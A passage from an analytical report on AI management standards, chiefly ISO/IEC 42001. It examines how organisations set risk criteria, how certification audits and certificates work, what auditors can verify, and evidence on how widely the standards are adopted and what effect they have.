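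Suppose the agency uses the higher criterion and treats the risk by having recruiters look again at some of the rejected applications, but the ratio stays at 0.70. Clause 8.3 then requires it to review the treatment and update the plan. If the agency concludes that retraining the software would cost too much, the responsible manager can accept the remaining risk, because clause 6.1.3 requires management's approval for this but does not require the remaining risk to meet the criterion.

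An auditor might reasonably object that a criterion means little if a manager can accept results that fail it. The agency could answer by including a procedure for exceptions in its AI policy, as Annex B recommends.

Control A.6.2.5 could make acceptance harder. It requires an organisation to ensure that "appropriate requirements are met prior to deployment". If the agency had adopted this control and made a ratio of 0.80 a requirement for release, it would break its own rule by releasing the software at 0.70. It would have to improve the software or formally change the requirement. A fixed release requirement is therefore a stronger commitment than a risk criterion, and a company that is serious about a threshold should make it a release requirement.

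In both cases the agency can conform while the same software shortlists the same people. The stricter criterion has some value because it makes the agency look for a remedy and record which manager accepted the result. But it also creates more work and more chances of a nonconformity, which gives a company a small incentive to choose the lower figure.

### Who should set the bar

The main objection to ISO/IEC 42001 is that the organisation decides what level it must meet. The risk criterion is the clearest example, but the organisation also chooses the scope, the objectives, which stakeholders' requirements to address and how often to repeat its assessments. Surve and colleagues point out that conformity does not show that an AI system is safe or secure. It also does not show that the system in the hiring example is fair.

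Defenders can reply that one standard has to fit every sector. Annex D mentions health, defence, transport, finance, employment and energy. A ratio of selection rates would be meaningless for software that predicts when a wind turbine needs repairs, and an error rate that is tolerable in film recommendations could be unacceptable in cancer screening. According to a note to clause 6.1.1, sectors define risk in different ways, so each organisation has to adopt a view of risk that suits its context.

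On this view, fixed thresholds belong in laws or in standards for particular products, where specialists can argue about the right figure for each use, and ISO/IEC 42001 would help organisations meet them. If a client's contract required a ratio of at least 0.80, for instance, the agency's policy would have to include a commitment to meet such requirements, and its objectives would have to take them into account. An analysis by the European Commission's research centre, cited in *AI Cards*, found ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 insufficient for the AI Act, and CEN and CENELEC later wrote a separate standard for it, EN 18286.

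An organisation can also test each system with a more specific method. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) used a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer to assess software that recognises emotions in faces. The first assessment found that the data did not contain enough information about race and age to show whether the software was fair. They changed the data, improved the model and assessed it again. They conclude that technical tests can reveal problems that documents miss. The study shows that an assessment can lead to changes in a system as well as in its paperwork, but it is not independent evidence that the software is good, because they assessed their own software and covered only two of the catalogue's six dimensions.

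The defenders' reply is convincing as an argument against a universal threshold, but less so where no law or product standard sets one, because the organisation's own figure is then the only one available. The comparison with ISO 9001 is also imperfect. ISO 9001 doesn't set a required level of product quality either, but dissatisfied customers can usually go elsewhere. The agency's customers are employers, who may be satisfied with the shortlist. The rejected women are not customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere.

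ISO/IEC 42001 could take a middle course between imposing a universal threshold and leaving organisations completely free to choose their own. It could require organisations in any sector to justify their criteria in writing, set them before seeing the results, and consult the people who bear the risk. IEEE's CertifAIEd programme already requires a justification for a system's bias threshold, so the idea is practical. The most useful addition would probably be a duty to publish the main criteria, since the agency's clients and applicants could then ask why it chose 0.65.

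## Auditing an AI management system and reading its certificate

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must have a certification body examine its management system. The procedure comes from ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO/IEC, 2015), which predates the AI standard and sets general rules for certifying management systems of every kind. ISO/IEC 42006 adds further rules for AI. This section uses the audit of an invented company as an example. The company makes a medicine-reminder robot for care homes and has 20 people working on its AI.

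### The first audit

The robot maker applies to a certification body and describes its sites, processes and staff. It must also name any consultant who helped with its management system. The certification body checks that it has suitable auditors, works out how many days they need and gives the robot maker their names. The robot maker can then object to an auditor, for example one who used to work for a competitor. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a summary by an American accreditation body, describes these steps and most of those that follow.

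Stage 1 is mainly a review of documents, such as the AI policy, risk criteria, impact assessments and statement of applicability. The auditors also check whether the company has started its own internal audits and management reviews, because a company that hasn't is not ready for stage 2. A stage 1 visit usually lasts two days, according to the *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from LRQA, a certification body. The auditors point out anything that could become a nonconformity, and the company has time to fix it before stage 2.

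In stage 2 the auditors check whether people do what the documents describe. They interview staff, watch them work and read records. If the robot maker's rules require an impact assessment before every software update, an auditor might pick an update from last month, check that its assessment was done before the release, and ask the engineer what result would have stopped it from going out. If the engineer cannot answer, the assessment was probably a formality.

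When auditors find a problem, they have to describe it and the evidence for it, but they may not suggest its cause or a solution, because an auditor who proposed a solution would have to judge their own idea at the next visit. Someone else at the certification body, who took no part in the audit, reads the auditors' report and decides whether to award the certificate.

### Samples and nonconformities

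Auditors cannot read everything, so they take samples. ISO/IEC therefore notes that an audit is "not a guarantee of 100 % conformity with requirements", and every audit report must include a disclaimer about sampling.

An auditor who checks only a sample of updates can miss skipped impact assessments. Suppose the robot maker released 40 updates last year, four of them without an assessment. If the auditor picks six at random, there is about a 51 per cent chance that all six have one and the auditor misses the problem. With 12 updates, the chance is still 22 per cent. Sampling is much more likely to catch a company that never does its assessments than one that skips them when it is in a hurry.

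A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's capability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it does not. Failing to assess one update that changed the colour of the robot's screen would probably be minor. It would be major if the company had never set up a way to assess updates. Several minor nonconformities under the same requirement can add up to a major one, because they suggest that the whole process has failed.

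A company has to correct a major nonconformity before it can get a certificate. If the certification body cannot verify the correction within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, the company only needs an acceptable plan to correct it, so it can receive its certificate while it still fails to meet a requirement.

An opinion published by European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, criticises this definition. Under the 2011 edition of the rules, failing to meet a requirement of the standard counted as major. Now an auditor can call the same failure minor if its effect on the intended results is unclear. The criticism seems especially relevant to ISO/IEC 42001, because the organisation being audited sets many of the intended results itself.

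### Surveillance and renewal

The certificate lasts three years. The certification body must do a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year, except in the year of renewal, and the first must take place within 12 months of the decision to certify. Surveillance audits are usually shorter than the initial certification audit and need not cover the whole system. Before the certificate expires, the certification body reviews the company's performance over the full period in a recertification audit, and a new cycle begins.

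This schedule suits a factory better than a software company. The robot maker could replace its language model the week after a surveillance audit, and the auditors might not examine the change for almost a year. It has to notify the certification body of important changes in the meantime, but what it reports depends largely on what it considers important.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 added

The earliest certifiers had only the general rules, which require competent auditors but let each certification body set its own criteria for competence. One body could have sent a machine learning specialist and another an information security auditor who had read the new standard, and the two certificates would have looked the same. When ISO/IEC 42006 came out in July 2025, BSI (2025) warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers and of "radically different levels of assessment". It also reported a shortage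 of qualified auditors and said that AI developers provide many of the assurance services sold in the UK. The risk was real, although BSI has an interest in making its competitors sound dubious.

ISO/IEC 42006 now sets minimum qualifications for auditors. Each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of audit training. They also need recent experience of auditing management systems. The team as a whole must be competent for everything within the scope, though no single auditor has to know every kind of AI. The team must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed.

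An auditor with only one year of AI work might notice that the robot maker has no test data from residents with hearing loss, but probably couldn't judge whether the tests of its language model were any good. The audit team can bring in a technical expert for that.

A transitional rule also applies to team leaders. They should have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but for up to two years after the year of publication, three information security audits are enough instead. An exception was hard to avoid because somebody had to lead the first audits, but it means that the leader of an audit in 2026 may have little experience of auditing AI.

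An annex to the final ISO/IEC draft sets the audit time, starting from the number of people involved in the AI life cycle and then adjusting for other factors. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, published by the audit firm Sensiba, gives figures that it attributes to the standard. A company with 16 to 25 people needs seven auditor days if it designs, develops and deploys its own AI, and four and a half if it only uses AI. Audit time rises more slowly than headcount, so a company of 140 people that builds its own AI would need 13 days.

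Seven days is about 56 hours. Surve and colleagues split the standard's main clauses into 159 questions, which leaves about 21 minutes for each, and the time also has to cover planning and the 38 controls. Auditors can cover all this only by sampling. A fixed minimum is still valuable, because without one a certification body could win customers by offering a quicker audit. Technical experts' time does not count towards the auditors' days on site, so a certification body can't replace auditors with experts. But a company could save money by leaving people out of its headcount, and Sensiba lists omitting support teams among common mistakes.

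ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certification body to ask before the audit whether the company will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certification body decides that its auditors cannot do their job without this material, the audit cannot go ahead until the company grants access. Leaving the decision to the certification body is a sensible safeguard, but a certifier that wants the company's business may decide that it does not need the material.

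### When the audited company pays

Under the general rules, a client's payment is "a potential threat to impartiality". ISO/IEC names three other threats: auditors reviewing their own work, coming to trust a client too much, and feeling intimidated.

The rules are strictest about auditors reviewing their own work. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids a certification body from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not do their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". It may not outsource the certification work to another firm. It may teach a public course if the course contains only general information.

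These bans matter because the same firms often sell both services. In its brochure *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Build trust in AI* (2025), KPMG Switzerland offers to find the gaps in a company's current arrangements and design an AI management system for it, and also presents itself as an accredited certification body. KPMG is allowed to sell both services, but not to the same client, and the brochure's small print says that some services may not be permissible for companies that KPMG audits. A buyer who sees a certificate could reasonably ask who designed the management system.

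The safeguards against the financial motive are weaker. The person who decides on the certificate did not conduct the audit, but that person and the auditor both work for a firm that wants to keep the client. The certification body has to identify conflicts of interest, document how it limits them and consult interested parties about its impartiality. It also needs insurance or similar cover, in proportion to its clients' turnover, for claims arising from its own failings. It risks losing its accreditation if the accreditation body finds its audits too lenient. These measures probably deter outright fraud, but they do less to prevent leniency in the many small decisions where an auditor could defend either answer, such as whether a nonconformity is major.

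*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) recommends changing external auditors periodically. A new auditor would be less inclined to trust the company's staff out of familiarity, but the company would still choose and pay that auditor. It would also help if certification bodies published how often they refuse or withdraw certificates. They already have to make the status of individual certificates available, so publishing these rates would not reveal any client's secrets.

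### A certificate line by line

A certificate is short, and most of the information a buyer needs is in its details. The table uses A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for the software company Automation Anywhere as an example.

| Item | On this certificate | What a buyer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | Automation Anywhere, Inc. | Is this the company that will sign the contract, or a parent or subsidiary? |
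| Standard | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Is it the AI standard, and not the one on information security? |
| Scope | AI-based automation products delivered to customers and hosted in cloud accounts that the company manages | Does this include the product and the type of hosting on offer? |
| Roles | AI provider and AI user | Do these match what the company does? |
| Statement of applicability | Version 1.2, 4 June 2025 | Which controls did the company leave out, and why? |
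| Location | Headquarters in San Jose, California | Do the people who build the product work there? |
| Dates | 21 October 2025 to 21 October 2028 | Is the certificate still valid? |
| Issuing body | A-LIGN Compliance and Security, Inc. | Has an accreditation body approved it for this standard? |

The scope matters most. The general rules require it to be clear and not misleading, as IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 8* (2021) explains, but it can still be narrow. Automation Anywhere's scope is fairly broad, since it includes all the AI-based products the company delivers, but a customer who wants to run the software on its own servers should still ask whether the certificate applies. The scope also mentions language models from outside suppliers such as Azure OpenAI. The auditors examined how Automation Anywhere manages its use of those models, not how the suppliers built them.

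Exclusions are harder to find, because a certificate describes only what is in scope. For ISO 9001, the quality standard, certifiers may not list the requirements they accepted as not applicable, according to European Accreditation's *Question 37.15 Certification documents (8.2 of ISO 17021-1)* (2019). An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is a little more helpful because it has to identify the version of the statement of applicability behind it, but companies need not attach the statement. Without it, a buyer could not learn, for example, that the maker of a hiring tool has no channel for outsiders to report harm. Customers have good reason to doubt a supplier that refuses to show its statement, even in confidence.

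A certifier's long record with other standards does not show that it is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. BSI has certified management systems for decades, but it announced UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 only in November 2025, in addition to accreditation from the Dutch body RvA (BSI, 2025). Buyers can check a certifier's status with the accreditation body, which is safer than relying on the accreditation mark.

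A-LIGN's certificate has a warning at the bottom that it does not imply certification of any product, process or service, and that the company may not put the certification mark on its products. ISO/IEC 42006 requires a similar statement on every certificate. Putting an "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" sticker on a robot would therefore break the rules, however good the company's management system was.

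### Four services at AWS

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, announced its certificate in November 2024. It covered four services: Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models; Amazon Q Business, a workplace assistant; Textract, which extracts text from documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. According to AWS's ISO/IEC 42001 page, the certification body was Schellman, which is accredited by ANAB in the United States. AWS also warns there that customers are "not automatically certified by association". A hospital that builds a diagnostic tool on Bedrock would need its own management system and audit to be certified.

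In *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*, Patil, who manages compliance programmes at AWS, reports that the November 2025 audit ended with no findings. Presumably the auditors found no nonconformities in what they examined, which is good for a company of this size. But AWS did not say how many days the audit took, which controls the auditors sampled or whether they looked at any harmful incidents. As the example of the 40 updates shows, an auditor can find nothing wrong even when several records are missing.

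Patil's announcement refers readers to AWS's *ISO and CSA STAR Certified* for a full list of certified services. The February 2026 version lists more than 150 services, including Rekognition, which analyses faces and other images. However, it covers certificates for information security, privacy, quality and similar subjects, not ISO/IEC 42001. A hurried buyer could conclude that Rekognition had passed an audit of its AI management, although it was not one of the four services announced in 2024. The page is precise about exclusions. For example, it lists Bedrock but excludes Bedrock Marketplace, and a customer who uses a model from the marketplace would need to notice that exclusion.

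### What an auditor can check

Some requirements are much easier to audit than others. An auditor can most easily check that a record exists, such as a signed and dated impact assessment. Checking that people followed a process takes more work, because the auditor has to compare records with interviews and observation. Checking whether a judgement was reasonable is harder still, since two competent auditors may disagree. The public cares most about outcomes, such as fewer missed doses in a care home.

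An auditor needs less discretion to check some outcomes than to assess a judgement. If a standard set a maximum number of missed doses, for example, the auditor could count them. But ethics standards rarely specify outcomes.

The table gives examples from four of the standards.

| Standard | Record | Process | Judgement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BS 8611 | A written ethical risk assessment | Reviewing hazards with the people affected | Whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable | Whether the robot poses no more ethical risk than a human operator |
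| IEEE 7000 | The value register | Involving stakeholders in the ranking of values | Whether the ranking is defensible | Acceptance tests with thresholds that the company sets |
| IEEE 7001 | A manual or an accident log | Little, because the levels describe features | Whether information is accessible to its users | Whether users actually understand the system, which the levels do not measure |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The statement of applicability | Repeating assessments when a system changes | Whether the risk criteria are appropriate | Results measured against the organisation's own objectives |

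IEEE 7001 is the easiest of the four to audit, because an assessor can usually inspect the feature itself, just as they would a record. ISO/IEC 42001 comes next, because most of its requirements concern records and processes. IEEE 7000 also produces good records, but its central step, ranking values, is a judgement, and an auditor can check only who took part and who signed. BS 8611 is the hardest to audit, because its most important recommendations call for judgements about risk. It is also a guide, so organisations cannot be certified against it.

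*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that ISO/IEC 42001 audits establish whether management processes exist but do not address how well staff understand their systems. This criticism is slightly too harsh, since clause 7 requires competent staff. But the usual evidence of competence is a training record, and auditors may be tempted to rely on it because it is easier to check than understanding. An engineer can attend a course on language models without being able to explain why the robot told a resident to take her tablets twice. A good auditor would ask the engineer to explain this, which the standard allows, but the standard does not specify how good the answer has to be.

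### Studies of AI audits

Research on ISO/IEC 42001 audits is scarce, partly because few have been done. *LAAF* (2026), which proposes an accountability framework for language model applications, describes the evidence on adoption as thin and notes that accredited certification began only in 2024–2025. Most of what researchers know comes from audits of AI in general.

Verma and colleagues reviewed that literature in a book chapter and concluded that AI is hard to audit because models are opaque, companies document their work poorly, good tools and measures are lacking, and laws are vague or in tension with one another. ISO/IEC 42001 mainly addresses poor documentation, by requiring companies to keep records that, according to the chapter, developers often regard as optional and too time-consuming. It does little about opaque models. Systems that keep learning after release are a particular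 problem because they may have changed since auditors approved them.

The chapter also distinguishes between audits of an organisation's processes and audits of a system's outputs. One of its examples is COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its formula was secret, but in 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared its predictions with what happened. They found that it had wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk about twice as often as white defendants. The developer disputed that this was bias. The journalists did not need the developer's permission or documents, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor works with the company's cooperation and could find good records without making that comparison. But the journalists could not have learned from the outputs alone who at the company had approved the program, or why.

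Verma and colleagues cite Ojewale and colleagues (2024) as evidence for the lack of tools. That study interviewed 35 auditors and found that they have plenty of tools for evaluating AI, but that these do not adequately support holding anyone accountable. For example, an auditor may be able to measure a robot's error rate but have no good way to make its maker act on the result. Interviews are suitable for finding out what practitioners lack, but they cannot show how often audits miss something important. The study also concerned the evaluation of AI in general, not certification against ISO/IEC 42001.

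Surve and colleagues looked more directly at the standard. Their method, CEDAR-42001, first records whether an organisation meets each requirement, then where in the system any weakness lies, how mature the practice is and what to do next. They tried it on a set of deliberately flawed documents they had written for Meridian, an invented maker of mobile robots. For instance, nobody at Meridian monitored how well its AI models performed in use, and the company had left the network that carries the robots' stop commands out of the scope of its management system.

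Meridian conformed on 143 of the 159 questions, or 90 per cent. Only 49 of those 143 answers, or 34 per cent, reached the method's "high assurance" category, which depends on evidence of monitoring, improvement and coordination between parts of the system. With other reasonable thresholds, the share ranged from 22 to 46 per cent. Because Meridian is an imaginary company, these figures cannot show how common such gaps are. Even with 90 per cent conformity, Meridian could not have received a certificate until it had corrected its seven major nonconformities.

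They then applied the method to a real accident. In October 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise in San Francisco. The taxi stopped, but then pulled over as programmed while the pedestrian was still underneath it. Surve and colleagues went through the 159 questions using public reports of the accident. They could assess only 51, and found nonconformities on 50 of them. The weaknesses were in the taxi's perception of the pedestrian, its decision to move, the remote staff's inability to intervene in time, and the company's communication and reporting afterwards.

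The exercise helped sort out what went wrong. Two of the major nonconformities, one about communication and one about the taxi's behaviour after a collision, would look equally serious in an ordinary audit report but need completely different remedies. Surve and colleagues acknowledge that they knew what had happened, used reports about failures and had no second assessor check their answers, so the exercise did not test whether an audit could have prevented the accident. A fairer test would give auditors only the records that existed the day before an accident, mixed with records from companies that had no accident, and see whether they could tell them apart. Auditors also need access to more than public records, because Surve and colleagues could not answer 108 questions, covering about two-thirds of the standard, even though the accident was well documented.

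## Measuring how widely the standards are used and whether they change outcomes

A buyer who reads a certificate carefully learns something about one supplier. Judging the standards themselves also requires knowing how many organisations use them and whether anybody is better off as a result. Both are hard to find out, the second much more so.

### Four ways to count users

A publisher can count how many copies of a standard are sold or downloaded, but this measures interest more than use. One robot maker may buy BS 8611 and only skim it, while twenty engineers at another company may share a single copy.

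Researchers can also count the policy documents that cite a standard. Citations show that officials have heard of the standard, which matters if they later write it into a contract or a law, but they are weak evidence of what engineers do. A third measure is the number of organisations that say they use a standard. Organisations can easily make this claim, and outsiders usually can't check it.

The number of valid certificates is the most reliable measure of how widely a standard is used, because an independent body has to issue each one. The count excludes organisations that follow a standard without paying for an audit, and no certificates exist for guides such as BS 8611 and ISO/IEC 23894.

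Measured growth in certification also depends on whether sites, certificates or companies are counted. The *Relazione annuale* (2026) of Accredia, Italy's accreditation body, reports that the number of Italian sites with a certified management system rose by 15.3 per cent in 2025, the number of certificates by 10.8 per cent and the number of companies holding them by 8.4 per cent. A certifier promoting its services would naturally quote the figure for sites, because it is the highest.

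Some certificates are also fake. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), the worldwide association of accreditation bodies until it closed at the start of 2026, ran a database called CertSearch where buyers can look up a supplier's certificates. IAF (2024) estimated that the CertSearch team detects 20,000 fakes a year.

### BS 8611 and the IEEE standards

The best evidence on BS 8611 concerns policy, and most of it is indirect. It comes from *Robot ethics to ethical robots*, a case study that the University of the West of England submitted to the 2021 national assessment of British research. The case study traces the standard back to the *Principles of Robotics*, which Alan Winfield, a professor at the university, helped to write. These principles led to the BSI working group that drafted BS 8611.

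The case study then lists work that Winfield's research influenced, including reports by committees of both houses of the British parliament, a study for the European Parliament and a review of how to train health service staff for digital technology. These documents draw on Winfield's evidence and papers, for instance on accident investigation, but the case study does not mention any that cite BS 8611. Its section on industry has two examples. A federation of more than 650 trade unions adopted the ethical black box as one of its principles for AI, and the company Sastra Robotics refers to IEEE's ethics initiative in a statement about its own rules.

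The university's case study names no manufacturer that uses BS 8611. British universities receive funding based partly on such case studies, so the university had an incentive to name one if it could. This suggests that few manufacturers were known to use the standard by 2020. Some may have used it without publicizing it, because a company cannot claim compliance with a guide and so gains little by advertising its use. The case study also predates the 2023 edition.

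The named users and supporters of IEEE 7000 are UNICEF, msg Plaut, the City of Vienna and BMW, which is few for such a general standard five years after publication. As with BS 8611, the list would miss companies that use the standard but have not said so publicly.

### How many organisations hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

The ISO Survey, an annual count of valid certificates, is the obvious source for how widely a standard is used. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024*, a certification company's summary of the results, covers 16 standards but not ISO/IEC 42001. That standard was only a year old at the end of 2024, and certifiers had barely begun certifying organizations to it. Small numbers alone don't explain its absence, since the survey includes ISO 29001, a quality standard for the oil and gas industry with only 26 certificates worldwide.

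National accreditation bodies have not made much more progress. Accredia's table covers nine kinds of management system, none of them for AI, and Accredia finished its pilot projects for accrediting ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers only in 2025. ISMS-AC (2026), Japan's accreditation body for information management, accredited its first two certifiers for the standard in January 2026. *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the joint accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand had accredited four by September. India's accreditation body, NABCB, promoted the scheme to certifiers in its *News Updates May 2026* (2026), but none of the four new accreditations it announced there was for AI. These figures count certifiers, not their clients, but they show that companies in several countries had few accredited certifiers to choose from until recently.

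Two estimates put the number of organizations worldwide with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate below 400. In an October 2026 press release, the Malaysian technology company Aventra claimed to be among "fewer than 400 organizations" with a certificate, but gave no source (LiveNews.co.nz, *Among the Giants*, 2026). NovelVista's *$440M Market Growth, the Rise of ISO/IEC 42001* (2026) puts the number at roughly 350 by the middle of 2026. NovelVista, which sells training courses on the standard, attributes the figure to "industry compilations" and warns that no official worldwide count exists. Both estimates may come from the same compilation, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is accurate.

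A certifier's own count offers a better test. *Cyber security e AI* (Savini, 2026), a conference presentation by a manager at DNV, a large certification body, reports that DNV had issued 46 certificates worldwide by 23 June 2026, six of them in Italy. If the total was 350, DNV had about 13 per cent of the market, a believable share for a firm of its size with many competitors. A total of 60 or 20,000 would be hard to believe. A compilation of public announcements would miss companies that did not announce anything, so the true figure may well be higher than 400. The evidence does not support an estimate more precise than "some hundreds".

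(Savini's slides also describe DNV's first certificate, for the IT company Cognizant in December 2024, as the first in the world. AWS had announced its certificate the month before.)

Several hundred organisations is very few compared with the number that could apply. ISO/IEC 42001 is open to users of AI as well as developers, and 20 per cent of EU enterprises used AI in 2025, according to *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page by the Estonian standards body EVS.

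AI certification has also started slowly compared with information security. In Japan, 144 organisations had a certified information security system at the end of the scheme's first year, according to ISMS-AC. The total was 423 a year later and 852 the year after that, and the latest is 8,470. Japan alone therefore had more certified organisations in the scheme's second year than the whole world may have had for AI two and a half years after ISO/IEC 42001 came out. But the Japanese total grew almost sixfold in the two years after the first count, so a slow start is weak evidence of low uptake later.

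### Why the official totals jump

There are far more certificates for the older standards, but the official figures are less reliable than they look. The table shows GlobalSTD's summary for five of these standards.

| Standard | Certificates in 2023 | Certificates in 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001, quality | 837,978 | 1,474,118 | 76% |
| ISO 14001, environment | 300,410 | 676,232 | 125% |
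| ISO 45001, health and safety at work | 185,166 | 542,527 | 193% |
| ISO/IEC 27001, information security | 47,291 | 96,709 | 104% |
| ISO 50001, energy | 24,924 | 38,482 | 54% |

It is hardly possible that the number of companies with a certified safety system almost tripled in a year. ISO's 2022 survey counted 1,265,216 certificates for ISO 9001, so the figures imply that the number fell by a third in 2023 and then rose above its 2022 level in 2024. Over the two years, the number of ISO 9001 certificates increased by about 17 per cent, which is much easier to believe.

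The likely explanation is a change in which certification bodies reported. ISO has to ask them for their numbers, and ISO (2017) warned that totals fluctuate because the number of participating bodies differs from year to year. Mesopartner, a consultancy, adds that many certification bodies treat their client data as a trade secret because they fear that competitors will poach their clients.

IAF then required certifiers to upload their certificates to CertSearch. The database held roughly half of an estimated 2.4 million certificates in 2024, and by January 2025 certifiers had uploaded more than 2.5 million (Johnston, 2025, *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications*). GlobalSTD gives CertSearch as the source of the 2024 figures. China has 44 per cent of all ISO 9001 certificates and 66 per cent of those for ISO 45001, so the world figure could change if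 a few large Chinese certifiers joined or left the count.

The survey will presumably one day include ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. Its first few totals may rise steeply, and part of the rise could again come from better reporting.

Even the better figures leave out some certificates, because the ISO Survey covers only certifiers accredited by IAF's members (IAF, *2020 ISO Survey Results Published*, 2021). It would not count a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an unaccredited body, although an industry compilation might well include that company.

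### Who gets certified, and why

Companies that sell to other companies have the clearest motive to get certified. Aventra promises in a press release that clients can "bypass these multi-month vendor review cycles", meaning the legal and purchasing checks that large companies make before approving new software. This is an advertisement, and a careful buyer would still read the certificate's scope and the statement of applicability. But if a certificate shortens even a few of these reviews, it may pay for itself even if the product doesn't change.

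Several of the certified organisations sell advice on AI governance, so their certificates also demonstrate the kind of work they sell. KPMG Canada (2026) said one reason for its certification was the "practical experience and insights" it could now share with clients who face the same questions. The consultancy EY Advisory obtained a certificate in Italy in April 2026 (ACM Cert, *Certificato N. IT26-08316*, 2026).

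Some of the first companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001 already held certificates for other standards. It was the third certificate for the financial services group IQ-EQ (2025), after information security and IT services. BSI markets ISO/IEC 42001 to companies with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate as "the logical next step", which is sensible advice because the two standards share so much of their structure. Many of the first companies to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 were therefore probably well organised before they started.

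Some managers hope for internal benefits. Fushida (2026), in *ISO/IEC 42001 認証事例紹介*, a talk about a certification at the Japanese IT company NTT DATA, presents AI governance as a "driver" of the company's AI use rather than a brake on it. The certificate covers the development and supply of one generative AI product. The argument is reasonable, because a company that wants to expand its use of AI needs some way to decide which uses are safe, but it is also what a supplier would want customers to hear.

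Motives are similar for standards in general. A 2025 survey by IFAN, the international federation of standards users, had 861 responses. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* reports that quality and safety were the main reasons for adopting standards, and legal compliance and suppliers' requirements were also important. People who answer a survey about standards probably favour them more than most, and quality is a more attractive reason to give than a customer's demand.

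Companies' actions may be better evidence than their statements. In Italy, public bodies often require an ISO 9001 certificate from companies that bid for contracts. Accredia links this requirement to the concentration of certified sites in construction, which depends heavily on public work. Construction still had the largest share of certified sites in 2025, at 15.3 per cent, down from 18.1 per cent in 2022.

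Like the AI ethics standards, Italy's standard on gender equality at work, UNI/PdR 125, concerns fairness, which customers do not usually see in a product. Italy gives certified employers a reduction in social security contributions and an advantage in public tenders. The number of certified sites rose from 823 in 2022 to 8,388 in 2023, 27,179 in 2024 and 46,008 in 2025, when it was more than four times the number certified for information security. An ethics standard can evidently spread fast if governments reward it. These counts do not show whether women at those sites are treated better, and a company that wants the reduction in contributions has a reason to do the minimum.

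### The price of reading a standard

Most formal standards cost money to read. ISO/IEC 42006, a short document, costs 159 Swiss francs, and users of ISO/IEC 42001 need several other standards too. Savini counts 12 standards needed to understand the core of ISO/IEC 42001. One, on terminology, is free. If the other 11 each cost as much as ISO/IEC 42006, the set would cost about 1,750 francs.

The price of the documents is a minor expense for a company that wants a certificate. The medicine-robot maker would also have to pay for seven days of auditors' time, and probably much more for its own staff's work. The price matters more to people and groups who will never apply for a certificate, such as a two-person start-up, a trade union, or someone whose application was rejected by certified software and who wants to know what the certificate required.

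IEEE offers many of its AI ethics standards, including IEEE 7000 and 7001, free of charge through its GET programme. Free access makes it easier for outsiders to criticise a standard or hold a company to it. It also makes downloads an even weaker sign of use than sales, because people can download a free standard without deciding whether it is worth paying for.

### Separating the effect of a standard from the choice to adopt it

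Comparing agencies with and without a certificate can overstate its effect if the certified agencies were already better. Suppose that recruitment agencies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate received 5.0 justified complaints per 1,000 applicants a year before certification and receive 4.0 now, while the rate at agencies without one fell from 10.5 to 10.0. The gap between the groups is now 6.0 complaints per 1,000, but it was 5.5 before certification, so a fairer estimate of the certificate's effect is a reduction of 0.5 per 1,000.

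Economists call the first part of the difference a selection effect, because better agencies choose to get certified. A buyer may not mind this, because if certificates go mainly to careful companies, they help buyers find those companies even if the audit changed nothing. A government that wants to reduce harm should care a great deal, because requiring certificates would not make careless companies careful.

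Comparisons over time can also mislead. A new manager might introduce the standard and replace a bad piece of software in the same year, and the standard would get the credit for any improvement the new software made. Researchers try to reduce this problem by comparing companies of similar size, industry and history.

*CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for scoring the risks of AI systems, cites two studies, one in logistics and one in clinics, that report benefits after organisations introduced ISO/IEC 42001, including resilience, reputation and customer trust. These are worth having, but they are mostly benefits to the organisation. The certificate itself could improve a company's reputation even if its software kept making the same mistakes.

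Nobody has run the parallel test of IEEE 7000 that Winkler describes. A similar trial of BS 8611 would be cheaper, because a research group could give several design teams the same robot, give half of the teams the guide, and ask independent assessors to look for ethical hazards in the results.

### What happened after companies adopted older standards

Researchers have had decades to study the older management-system standards, and some of their results are encouraging. The best parallel is probably workplace safety. In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) used certifiers' records and official injury data to study OHSAS 18001, the predecessor of ISO 45001, in American workplaces. They found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than others, and that certification then reduced their injury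 and illness cases by about 20 per cent.

A fall of a fifth is substantial, and the outcome measured is harm to people rather than profits. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified workplaces might suggest a much larger effect, because part of the gap between them existed before any audit.

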